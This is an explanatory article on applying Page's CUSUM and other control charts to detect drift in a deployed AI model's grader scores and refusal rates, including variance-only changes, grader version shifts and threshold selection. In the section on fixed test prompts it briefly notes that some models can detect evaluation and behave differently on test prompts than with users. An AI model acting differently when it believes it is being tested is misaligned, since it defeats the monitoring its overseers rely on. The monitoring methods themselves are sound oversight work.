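# Using Page's CUSUM to detect drift in a deployed AI model's outputs, including changes in variance alone

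## What it means to watch a deployed model for change

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a statistical procedure for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for use in factories. The procedure updates a running total of evidence for a change with each new measurement, and raises an alarm when the total passes a fixed level. People have since applied this kind of change detection to epidemics, computer intrusions, earthquakes and the analysis of historical texts.

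An operator can track a deployed AI model's outputs by recording a quality score for each answer, whether the model refused each request, or the number of errors per hour. Most uses of CUSUM monitor the average of such a measurement. But a model can get worse while its average quality score stays the same, if its good answers get better and its bad ones get worse. Detecting that change requires a chart that monitors the variance of the scores.

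### Why outputs change when nobody meant them to

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, stay the same from one request to the next, but its answers also depend on the system around them. Serving software spreads the computation over many machines, rounds the arithmetic and picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. The operator puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of every conversation. Many products also have a retrieval step, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. An engineer who edits any of these to save money or fix an unrelated bug can change the answers unintentionally, and Anthropic has documented production failures of this sort. Sometimes the operator swaps in a new version of the model, which improves most things but breaks a few without obvious signs.

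Users can also change a model's outputs, even if the operator changes nothing. Suppose the school term starts and users send many homework questions that are harder than the summer's questions. The average quality score then drops, though the system has no fault. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, also lists as sources of change the tools a model can call, the policy that governs refusals, and hostile users who probe for weaknesses.

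"Drift" here covers all of these cases and means a lasting change, sudden or gradual, in the distribution of whatever output statistic the operator monitors. The older machine-learning term "concept drift" is usually narrower, as Xie notes, and refers to a change in the incoming data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Because the definition used here is wide, an alarm is evidence that the outputs have changed, but the operator has to investigate separately to find out whether the cause was a bug or the school calendar.

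### One stream, two distributions

To apply statistics to conversations, someone has to turn them into numbers. Xie records each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback from the user or a tool, then applies a scoring function that reduces the record to one number. The scores form a sequence Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on. In the simplest model, every score before some moment κ comes from a distribution F₀ (the possible values and how often each occurs), and every score after κ comes from a different distribution F₁. Nobody knows κ, and usually nobody knows F₁ either, because the effect of a bug on the scores is hard to predict.

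The stream is "in control" while it follows F₀ and "out of control" after κ. The terms come from Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. A controlled quality in his sense still varies, but past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. Shewhart (1931) illustrates this in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* by asking the reader to write the letter *a* over and over, trying to make every copy the same. The copies will still differ, but one person's *a*'s vary within a range that is recognisably different from another person's.

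For items that are simply good or bad, Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) give a stricter definition, under which a process is in control if each item has the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. The definition also applies to a chatbot if the items are requests and "defective" is replaced with "refused". Neither definition requires the process to perform well, so a model that wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests every week is in control.

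### Mean and variance

Say an automatic grader scores answers from 0 to 10, and six answers on Monday get 7, 8, 5, 7, 8 and 7. They add up to 42, so the mean is 7. To measure the spread, take each score's distance from the mean (0, 1, −2, 0, 1, 0), square the distances, and average the squares: 6 divided by 6, which is 1. That is the variance. The standard deviation is its square root, also 1 here, and it has the advantage of being in the same units as the scores. (When estimating the variance of a larger population from a sample, statisticians usually divide by one less than the number of scores. With thousands of scores it makes no difference.)

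On Tuesday the scores are 10, 4, 9, 6, 7 and 6. They also add up to 42, so the mean is still 7. But the squared distances from the mean now add up to 24, which makes the variance 4 and the standard deviation 2. A dashboard that shows the daily average would show 7 for both days. A user who needed every answer to score at least 5 would have had no problem on Monday but would have received one inadequate answer on Tuesday.

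Quality engineers have worried about variance-only changes like this one from the start. Shewhart treated a change in the standard deviation alone as a separate problem from a change in the average, and he chose a separate statistic for it, the standard deviation of each sample.

### False alarms against delay

Given a baseline mean and standard deviation, the obvious rule is to raise an alarm when a new point lands too far from the mean. Suppose each point is the average score for one hour, and these averages are normally distributed. If the limits are two standard deviations either side of the mean, 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in which nothing is wrong will produce around 46 false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, there will be about three.

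If the mean suddenly moves by two standard deviations, the tight limits catch it after two hours on average, and the loose ones after a little over six. For any one rule, fewer false alarms mean a longer detection delay. Shewhart saw this as a question of money, weighing the cost of hunting for trouble that doesn't exist against the cost of overlooking real trouble. He also warned that a value inside the limits is not enough to show that the process still meets its standard.

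A team that doesn't know about control charts will probably use an ordinary significance test. Every morning it compares yesterday's scores with the baseline, and it investigates if the difference is significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With fresh data each day, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% after two weeks, 79% after thirty days and 99% after ninety.

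Retesting all the data so far at each look is a bit better, because each look shares most of its data with the one before, but it still gives far too many false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports simulated surveys in which respondents chose between two profiles by coin flip, so there was no effect to find. A standard 5% test, run continuously as the answers came in, gave a "significant" result at some point in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. A test built for continuous looking did so in under 5%.

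*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) finds the same mistake in machine-learning practice, where teams run detectors over many features and time windows with default thresholds meant for a single test. The standard fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, that leaves about 0.014% per day, which is so strict that the tests will miss many real problems. The choice of a year is also arbitrary, because monitoring has no fixed end and therefore no natural number of tests to divide by.

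It makes more sense to accept that false alarms will happen and to decide how often. When the time of the change is unknown and has no assumed probability distribution, the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*. Theorists therefore use the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. An operator can choose a sensible value for this average, such as three months if one wasted investigation per quarter is acceptable.

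### Shewhart's chart and its blind spot

According to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, Shewhart's control chart first appeared as a sketch in a memorandum of 16 May 1924. An inspector plots each new measurement on the chart and looks for trouble when a point falls outside an upper or lower limit. Shewhart put the limits three standard deviations from the centre, a choice he admitted came from experience. Theory gives that choice only limited support. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least eight ninths of the points will fall inside the limits, whatever the distribution, and for a normal distribution the share is 99.7%.

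The chart is easy to run and good at catching large jumps. Its weakness is that it tests each point separately. Aue and Kirch (2024), in *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page*, call it closer to repeated outlier detection than to change detection.

Small shifts are hard to see in individual observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a stream whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, and the change isn't visible in the plot. A three-sigma chart would do little better. It would raise a false alarm about once in 370 observations before the change and alarm about once in 353 after it, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a change. Their statistic, which is due to the mathematician Albert Shiryaev and related to Page's, accumulates evidence across observations. It stayed near zero before the change and crossed its threshold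 around observation 1,000. That delay of about 500 observations is long, but a chatbot with heavy traffic produces that many outputs in minutes.

The Monday scores show why accumulating deviations works. Suppose the baseline mean is 7 with a standard deviation of 1, and the next six scores are 6, 6, 7, 5, 6 and 6. Shewhart's limits are 4 and 10, so no single score comes close to raising an alarm. But the scores add up to 6 less than the baseline total expected for six answers, and chance alone typically moves such a total by only about 2.4, so the run as a whole is suspicious.

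### What Page added to Wald's test

Abraham Wald published a method for adding up evidence, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, nine years before Page's CUSUM. An inspector could use it to decide whether 1% or 3% of the parts in a batch are defective. After checking each part, the inspector adds a log-likelihood ratio to a running sum. This is the log of the ratio between the result's probability at a 3% defect rate and its probability at 1%. The inspector judges the batch bad if the sum rises above an upper boundary, judges it good if the sum falls below a lower one, and otherwise checks another part. Clear cases end early, so the inspector checks fewer parts.

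Page's *Continuous Inspection Schemes* deals with a different problem, in which articles are sampled from ongoing production and the quality may be fine today and fail next week. A verdict of "good" is no use there, because the inspector has to keep sampling anyway. But if the sum kept falling through months of good output, it would have to rise a long way before it could signal a fault. Page therefore kept the upper boundary and replaced the lower one with a floor at zero. Whenever the sum would go negative, it restarts from zero, which amounts to starting Wald's test again each time the evidence for a fault runs out.

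Page also introduced a measure that people still use, the average run length, which is the expected number of articles sampled before someone takes action. When quality is satisfactory, a long run length means few false alarms. When quality is poor, the run length measures the delay before anyone fixes the machine, and so how much scrap is produced in the meantime.

Page designed CUSUM to be easy for inspectors to use, and the proofs of its optimality came later. Gary Lorden showed that, as false alarms become rarer, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case detection delay. George Moustakides then showed that it is exactly optimal by that criterion. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that these results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. An operator of a language model cannot rely on either condition. Aue and Kirch review CUSUM tests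 with a different goal, which is to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, as an ordinary significance test does for a single look at the data.

### From factory items to language models

In a paper written for an invited discussion in *The American Statistician*, Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, argues that trustworthy deployment of language models is a problem of statistical process control, the discipline that Shewhart founded. Even a thorough check before release covers only the system as it was that day. After release, it is more useful to ask whether the system's behaviour has changed than whether a particular answer is good. Xie proposes defining a score tied to something that matters, estimating how the score behaves in normal operation, and running an online rule that detects persistent departures from that behaviour.

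This is a position paper with no experiments, but *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) has already applied the same idea within a single response. It treats the word where a model starts to make things up as the moment of change.

The argument seems right that an operator with a stream of scores and an unknown moment of failure is in much the same position as Page's inspector. The comparison is weakest on independence. Factory parts don't affect each other, but a user who gets a poor answer will often rephrase the question and get a second poor answer for the same reason. Xie acknowledges this and suggests that for language models, the change to watch for may be in how each score depends on the ones before it. A standard CUSUM counts the two poor answers in full as separate evidence, so on real traffic it can raise false alarms far more often than intended.

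## Choosing which outputs to record and how to group them

A CUSUM chart can only detect changes that affect the numbers fed into it. An operator must therefore decide what to measure about each answer, which requests to measure it on, and whether to feed the chart single values or averages over an hour or a day. The last choice matters because averaging can hide a change in variance almost completely.

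### Scores from a grader

The usual way to score free-text answers is to have a second language model grade them against written criteria. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, puts the price at $0.00156 per answer for a strong grader and about $0.0002 for a cheap one. With the strong grader, scoring a million answers a day would cost about $1,560 a day, and scoring a random sample of 1,000 an hour would cost about $37 a day. The scores are available almost immediately.

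The main weakness of monitoring a grader model's scores is that its provider can change the model without notice. The scores then shift even though the answers are as good as before. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same few hundred machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen's scores were higher than the old one's by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote comments specific to each one. Its average score also rose, but that doesn't show that the grader had stopped telling good proposals from bad ones. The collapse in variance does show this, which is a reason to raise an alarm when variance falls as well as when it rises.

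To check the grader separately, Li has it regularly re-score a fixed set of answers that people have already labelled. Because the answers and labels stay the same, any change in the gap between the labels and the grader's scores must come from the grader. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 such calls before switching to a new version. But a fixed set won't show that the grading criteria have gone out of date. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label about 300 fresh items every week, partly for that reason.

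### Refusal flags

A refusal flag is 1 if the model declined a request and 0 if it answered, so the average of many flags is the refusal rate. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three ways to set the flag: search for stock phrases such as "I cannot", run a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, or ask a general-purpose language model. Phrase matching needs almost no computing power, a classifier needs some, and providers of commercial language models charge for every response.

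The three methods can give very different refusal rates. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared them with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. The annotators labeled 94 responses as refusals. Phrase matching caught 53 of these and wrongly flagged 4 other responses, while the classifier caught 87 and wrongly flagged 13. The refusal rate was therefore 47% by human labels, 28.5% by phrase matching and 50% by the classifier. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels most often, on 94% of responses.

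Other comparisons found smaller gaps. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), the WildGuard classifier agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, and phrase matching agreed on 90.0%. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) reports refusal rates of 24.5% by rules and 29.5% by classifier on the same set of responses. An operator who switched methods would see the refusal rate change by five percentage points even if the model stayed the same.

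Drift detection depends more on constant error rates than on low ones. Suppose the true refusal rate doubles from 2% to 4%, and both detectors make errors as often as they did on those 200 responses. The recorded rate would rise from 4.8% to 5.9% with phrase matching and from 13.9% to 15.5% with the classifier. These shifts are almost the same size relative to the noise in a single flag (0.049 and 0.046 standard deviations), so phrase matching would work about as well as the classifier. The bigger risk with phrase matching is that a new model version might refuse in different words, which would lower the recorded rate even if the model refused just as often.

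### Labels and confidence

If a model's predictions later prove right or wrong, as when it predicts whether a card payment is fraudulent, the most direct statistic is its error rate. A related statistic is calibration error, the gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right. If predictions made with 80% confidence are right 70% of the time, the gap is ten percentage points. Estimating this gap takes many predictions, but a chart can use the confidence minus the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) for each prediction. This difference averages zero for a well-calibrated model.

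Recording a model's errors requires true labels. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report by the US standards institute NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing labels as a barrier to monitoring, since labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. A bank may learn of a fraud only when the customer disputes the charge weeks later, and an alarm based on errors will be at least that late. The measured error rate can also change while the model stays the same, for example if the bank's investigators start checking a different kind of payment.

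Until labels arrive, an operator can track the model's confidence, which is available immediately and takes almost no effort to record. For language models, the probabilities of the generated words can serve as a measure of confidence. But confidence also falls when users send harder inputs, and a model can stay just as confident after it starts making mistakes, so it seems best to treat confidence as an early hint. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies and lists accuracy as a metric in 28 of them, but prediction confidence scores in only three.

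### Live traffic or fixed prompts

Measurements on live traffic show what users receive, including answers to requests that nobody thought to test, but they also change when the users or their requests change, as at the start of a school term. The alternative is to send the same prompts every hour or every day. If the scores on those prompts change by more than chance, the cause must be in the system or the grader. This is useful to a company that rents its model, because providers can change their serving software or safety layers without changing the version name (Żatuchin, 2026, *The Dice Roll Method*).

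Fixed prompts also reduce noise, because much of the variation in live scores comes from differences between requests. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, three models each answered 250 questions five times, and each answer's score was the number of brands it named, on a log scale. About 84% of the variance was between combinations of model and question, and 16% was between repeats of the same question to the same model. Brand recommendation is a narrow task, and these shares will differ for other tasks.

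A fixed set of short English prompts will not reveal a fault that affects only long conversations in Portuguese. Each run also requires extra model calls and grader calls. Rao and colleagues note that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so their behaviour on test prompts may not match their behaviour with users. I would use both fixed prompts and live traffic, because fixed prompts give a cleaner signal about the system and only live traffic covers the faults that nobody anticipated.

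### The rules of one production monitor

There is no standard method for choosing which outputs to record or how to group them. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to set baselines and how large a deviation should trigger action, and one said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". In *MOSS*, Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of one company's approach. The MOSS system monitors product recommendations, search results and offers at a large US retailer, where problems take days to show up in clicks and purchases.

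Every four hours, MOSS samples products, favouring the popular ones, and looks up what the shop recommends alongside them. A grader, OpenAI's o3, scores each recommendation from 1 to 10, and a score of 3 or less counts as an alert. For each type of recommendation, MOSS stores the mean score, the median, the share of alerts and the number of recommendations scored. It then makes two comparisons:

| Check | What it compares | Warning | Critical alert |
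|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Current run against the last 7 days | Mean down 1.5 points, or alert rate up 15 percentage points | Mean down 2.5 points, or alert rate up 25 percentage points |
| Gradual | Last 7 days against the last 30 days | Mean down 1 point, or alert rate up 10 percentage points | Mean down 2 points, or alert rate up 20 percentage points |

A sudden rise of 2 points in the mean also raises an alert, because it is more likely to come from faulty data than from a real improvement. Drift alerts stay off until there are three days of history.

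Nesen and colleagues chose these limits by judgement and have not yet measured the detection delay or the false alarm rate, but simple arithmetic shows what the limits on the mean will miss. Suppose the mean suddenly drops by 1.2 points and stays there, which is less than the 1.5 points that the abrupt check requires. After a week, the 7-day average has fallen by the full 1.2 points, but the 30-day average has also fallen by 7/30 of 1.2, or 0.28, because it includes that week. The gap between the averages peaks at 0.92 points, just short of a warning, and then shrinks as the 30-day average catches up. With steady traffic, any sudden drop of less than about 1.3 points will stay within both limits on the mean unless random variation pushes the averages past one. A slow decline has to reach about 2.6 points a month to exceed the limits, on a scale of 1 to 10.

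The limits on the alert rate will detect some of these drops, depending on how many scores fall to 3 or below. When Nesen and colleagues compared an old and a new way of choosing product bundles, the old way had a mean score 2.25 points lower and an alert rate 31.8 percentage points higher. At that ratio, a sudden drop of 1.2 points would raise the alert rate by about 17 percentage points, enough for a warning, but no check would detect a drop of 0.8 points.

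The data could support much tighter limits. In one production run, the smallest of three groups had 247 recommendations. Even with the largest standard deviation the scale allows, 4.5, the standard error of their mean score would be about 0.29 points if the scores were independent. The 1.5-point limit is more than five times that. Scores for the same product are probably correlated, which would make the standard error larger, but a CUSUM that accumulated evidence over the six runs a day should still detect smaller drops than these rules do.

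MOSS does not store the variance of the scores. A wider spread raises its alert rate, because more recommendations score 3 or below, but the effect is weak. If the scores are roughly normal with mean 6 and their standard deviation grows from 1.5 to 2.25, the alert rate rises from about 2% to 9%, which is not enough to trigger a warning.

### Comparing whole distributions

Many teams compare the whole distribution of recent values with that of an earlier window. For changes in input data, Naveed and colleagues found 19 studies that used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, nine that used the population stability index, and only one that used a cumulative sum. The first two methods can both respond to a change in variance alone, though not equally well.

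The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks at the share of values at or below each possible level, in each window, and takes the largest difference between the two shares. Take the two days of scores from earlier, both with a mean of 7. One of the six Monday scores was 6 or lower, against three of the six on Tuesday, a difference of one third. No other level gives a larger one, so the test statistic is one third. (Six scores a day are far too few for this to be significant.)

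The test is much better at detecting shifts in the mean than changes in variance alone. If a normal distribution's standard deviation doubles and its mean stays the same, the largest difference in cumulative shares is 0.16, the same as for a shift in the mean of only 0.4 standard deviations. The difference is small because the two curves of cumulative shares cross at the mean, so they can't get far apart on either side.

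The population stability index sorts the values into bins and compares the share p of each bin in the baseline with its share q now:

index = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

By custom, a value under 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and anything higher calls for action. If each bin holds a tenth of a normally distributed baseline, doubling the standard deviation gives an index of about 0.49, so the index can detect a large change in spread. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), building on earlier work by Yurdakul and Naranjo, criticises the customary cut-offs because they ignore the amount of data. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by nm/(n + m), where n and m are the two sample sizes, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus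 one.

With ten bins and 100 values in each window, the index will therefore exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time when nothing has changed, and 0.25 about 19% of the time. With large samples, the cut-offs are too high. In Ba's example, a banking chatbot receives 5,000 messages a week in five categories. The share of balance enquiries rises from 25% to 33%, but the index is only 0.036, which counts as "little change". With that much data, chance alone would push the index above 0.0038 in only 5% of comparisons.

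I think Ba is slightly unfair to call the customary cut-offs doubly misleading here. The index measures the size of a change, and a bank might reasonably decide that a few more balance enquiries don't matter. With enough data, a significance test will flag changes too small to matter. The false alarms in small samples are a more serious problem.

Calibrating a single comparison doesn't correct for the extra false alarms that come from repeating it, and Ba suggests a CUSUM as one remedy. *Who Drifted* describes the industry default for checking a grader as a test on a rolling window, repeated with every new observation. When Li simulated this method, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

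### What averaging does to a change in variance

Operators usually group requests by topic or by time before charting them. Grouping by topic helps when a fault affects only some topics. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell in a single topic, and a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild version of the fault, even when the strong grader scored 30% of the answers. A monitor that kept a separate tally for each topic did detect it at the same grading rates. However, each extra tally can also raise false alarms, so each one needs a stricter threshold.

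Grouping by time means replacing individual scores with, say, hourly averages. To see the effect, suppose we measure scores in standard deviations from the baseline mean, so the baseline has mean 0 and variance 1. Now suppose a bug makes 0.8% of requests score 3 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would. The mean falls by only 0.008 × 3 = 0.024, but the variance rises by about 7%, to 1 + 0.008 × 0.992 × 3² ≈ 1.071.

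If 1,000 requests arrive every hour and their scores are independent, the hourly average has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. The fall of 0.024 is therefore about 0.76 standard deviations of the hourly average, which is a reasonable target for a mean chart. Averaging combines the evidence from 1,000 requests into one point without adding any information about the mean.

Averaging by hour makes the change in variance too small to detect in a realistic amount of data. The standard deviation of the hourly averages rises from 0.0316 to 0.0327, a 7% increase in variance. A week has 168 hours, and a variance estimated from 168 averages has a standard error of about 11%. In practice, detection would be even harder because hourly averages also vary with the time of day and the mix of users. If that adds a standard deviation of 0.05 between hours, the bug raises the variance of the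 averages by only 2%.

The variance *within* each hour still shows the change. For normally distributed scores, a variance estimated from 1,000 requests has a standard error of about 4.5%, so a 7% increase is 1.6 standard errors in a single hour. In this example, that signal is twice as strong as the signal in the mean. Real scores often have more extreme values than a normal distribution, which makes the estimated variance noisier and reduces the advantage.

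The difference is even greater if the mean does not change. Suppose another 0.8% of requests score 3 standard deviations higher, which cancels the shift in the mean. A chart of hourly averages then shows almost no change, but the variance within each hour rises by 14%, or more than three standard errors.

For graded scores, the operator should record the variance within each group as well as the average. This only requires storing the number of requests, the sum of their scores and the sum of the squared scores, which can be added up later to combine hourly groups into daily ones. Refusal flags don't need the sum of squares, because if a share p of the flags in a group are 1, their variance is always p(1 − p). Only the clustering of refusals in some hours or conversations could add information beyond the refusal rate.

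## Running Page's CUSUM on an average or a refusal rate

Running Page's procedure on a stream of scores or refusal flags requires storing one number and updating it with one line of arithmetic per observation. Choosing the reference value k and the threshold h is harder. Together, these values determine the size of change the chart is tuned to, how often it raises a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change.

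### Evidence for a change with an unknown start

The grader scores from earlier have a baseline mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator might worry that the mean will fall to 6. The log-likelihood ratio of a score x compares how probable x is under the two means. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it equals 6.5 − x. A score of 6 therefore adds 0.5 to the evidence for a fall, a score of 5 adds 1.5, and a score of 7 subtracts 0.5.

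Each score contributes −0.5 on average while the mean is 7, and +0.5 after it drops to 6. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* builds all its methods on this change of sign. Whatever the two distributions are, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the assumed change and positive on average after it.

If the operator knew when the fall would have begun, they could simply add up the ratios from that point on. Since they don't, they can try every possible starting point and keep the largest total. Here are eight scores in order, the last six of which are the suspicious run from earlier:

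| Score | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a fall | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total from this score to the last | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CUSUM after this score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The largest total is 3.0, for a fall that began with the third score. Since e³ is about 20, the last six scores are about 20 times as probable if the mean fell to 6 as if it stayed at 7. This ratio overstates the evidence for a fall, because the operator looked at the data first and then picked the starting point with the largest total. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for this.

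Trying every starting point would be slow after a million requests, but there is a shortcut. A new observation changes the totals of all the earlier starting points by the same amount, so whichever was in the lead stays in the lead. The only new candidate is a change that begins with this observation, and its total starts from zero. The operator can therefore forget everything except the leading total, and can replace even that with zero if it goes negative, because a fresh start would then do better. If s is the log-likelihood ratio of the newest observation, the rule is

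C = max(0, previous C + s)

with an alarm when C passes a threshold. The last row of the table follows this rule and ends at the same 3.0. Page reached the same rule from another direction, by restarting Wald's test every time its sum fell to zero.

### Why k is half the shift

To use the rule on any normally distributed statistic, first standardise each observation by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation. Call the result z. If the operator wants to detect a rise of δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is δ × (z − δ/2). The multiplier δ is the same for every observation, so dropping it changes nothing as long as the operator rescales the threshold to match. What remains is the familiar form of the chart:

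C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − k), with an alarm when C⁺ > h

Here k = δ/2, half the shift sought. The bell curves for before and after the change cross at k, so an observation equal to k is equally likely under either and should not count as evidence. On average, the sum falls by k per observation before the change, until it reaches the floor at zero, and rises by k per observation afterwards.

This chart detects only rises. For falls, the operator runs a second one with the sign of z reversed:

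C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − k), with an alarm when C⁻ > h

The two together make a two-sided CUSUM. In the table above, C⁻ reached 3.0 with k = 0.5. If h is 5 and every later score is a 6, each one adds 0.5 to C⁻ and the fifth sets off the alarm.

In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) simulates 20 points, each the average of five measurements. The mean rises by 0.45 standard deviations of such an average at the eleventh point. With k = 0.25 and h = 5.597, the sum is 1.57 just before the change, then 3.40, 4.14 and 6.79, so the CUSUM signals at the third point after the change. A three-sigma chart never signals, because no point is more than 2.9 standard deviations from the baseline.

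The chart detects the change sooner than usual in this example because the ten points after it happen to average 1.38 standard deviations above the baseline, three times the expected amount. The formula in the next part gives a typical delay of about 22 points for this chart and this shift.

An operator rarely knows how big the next fault will be. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests designing for the smallest change that matters, the most likely one, or the one that would do the most harm if missed. The chart is optimal only for the size the operator picks. A more elaborate method, the generalised likelihood ratio, estimates both the size of the change and its starting time, but it doesn't reduce to a one-line update, so the operator has to store past observations.

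### How often it is wrong and how soon it is right

The statistician David Siegmund found an approximation that gives both the ARL0 and the ARL1 of a one-sided chart. As *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) sets it out, let b = h + 1.166, and let Δ be the true shift minus k, both in standard deviations. Then

ARL ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

If Δ is zero, the formula becomes b². The sum moves in jumps, so it usually overshoots h, and the 1.166 corrects for this.

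With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b = 6.166. When nothing has changed, the true shift is 0 and Δ = −0.5. The formula gives (476.3 − 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 938 observations between false alarms on the upward chart. The downward chart has the same ARL0. False alarm rates add, so 1/ARL for the pair is the sum of 1/ARL for each chart, and the two-sided ARL0 is half of 938, or 469.

If the mean rises by one standard deviation, Δ = +0.5 and the formula gives (0.002 + 6.166 − 1) / 0.5, or about 10.3 observations. The downward chart is so unlikely to raise an alarm in that time that it doesn't affect this result.

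With h = 4, the same steps give a two-sided ARL0 of 169 and a delay of 8.3. Raising h from 4 to 5 makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two observations to the delay, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with h while the delay grows only linearly.

A three-sigma Shewhart chart has an ARL0 of 370 and needs about 44 observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10 for the CUSUM with h = 5. For a shift of three standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 observations compared with about 2.4. Bourazas points out that a one-sided Shewhart chart is a CUSUM with k = 3 and h = 0, which makes it the ideal chart for a shift of six standard deviations. People often run both charts, using the Shewhart chart to catch sudden large faults and the CUSUM to catch small lasting ones.

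The formula also shows what happens when the operator guesses the wrong shift size. The thresholds below come from Bourazas's table and give each one-sided chart an ARL0 of about 370.

| Chart | Delay if the shift is 0.5 | Delay if the shift is 1 | Delay if the shift is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25, h = 6.708 | 24 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| k = 0.5, h = 4.095 | 28 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| k = 1, h = 2.175 | 48 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

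The chart designed for a given shift detects it fastest. But the chart with the smallest k is never more than 1.5 observations slower than the fastest chart, while the one with the largest k takes twice as long as the fastest to detect the small shift. An operator who is unsure what size of shift to expect should probably choose a smaller k.

Menelaus, a Python library for drift detection, includes a two-sided CUSUM with defaults of k = 0.005 and h = 5, though its documentation gives the default h as 50. With k so close to zero, almost nothing pulls the sum back down, and Siegmund's formula gives a false alarm about every 19 observations at h = 5. At h = 50, false alarms would come about every 1,560 observations, but a shift of one standard deviation would take about 51 observations to detect. A chart with k = 0.5 and the same ARL0 would need about 13. Anyone who uses the library should set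 both k and h by hand.

### From observations to days

Siegmund's formula counts observations, so its meaning in days depends on what one observation is:

| One observation is | False alarm with h = 4 (every 169) | False alarm with h = 5 (every 469) |
|---|---|---|
| A single request, at 10,000 a day | Every 24 minutes | Every 68 minutes |
| An hourly average | Every 7 days | Every 20 days |
| A daily average | Every 5½ months | Every 15 months |

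Textbook settings that suit a factory taking one sample an hour therefore raise far too many false alarms on individual requests. The same problem arises when monitoring a single response. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* monitors a model's output token by token (a token is a word or part of one), and a typical response in its data has about 120 tokens. An ARL0 of 100 tokens would mean roughly one false alarm per response. Limiting false alarms to 1% of good responses would take an ARL0 of around 10,000 tokens.

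Suppose an operator charts hourly averages and wants to choose h, accepting one false alarm every 90 days. The pair of charts must then average 2,160 observations between false alarms, so each chart needs an ARL0 of 4,320. With k = 0.5, the formula gives h ≈ 6.5, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 13 hours to detect. Compared with h = 5, false alarms are four to five times rarer and detection takes three hours longer.

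The 90 days are only an average. False alarms arrive almost at random, so there is about a 28% chance of one in the first 30 days and a 50% chance of one within 62 days. A few very long runs strongly influence the average, as *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) notes. Errors in the estimated baseline can also make the real average far shorter than 90 days.

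### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Any method can detect a change quickly if it is allowed enough false alarms, so a claim that CUSUM is optimal needs a fair basis for comparison, which Lorden (1971) supplied in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*.

Lorden's criterion considers only rules whose ARL0 is at least some chosen number γ. It then judges each rule by its worst case, which is the average delay when the change comes at the least favourable moment, after the least favourable data. If T is the time of the alarm and κ the moment of the change, the aim is to minimise

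the largest possible value of E[(T − κ)⁺ | all data up to κ], subject to ARL0 ≥ γ

where the ⁺ means that an alarm before the change counts as zero delay. For a CUSUM, the least favourable data are those that leave the sum at zero when the change comes. If the sum happens to be above zero, it has a head start. Siegmund's formula assumes a start from zero, so the delays worked out above are worst-case averages in Lorden's sense.

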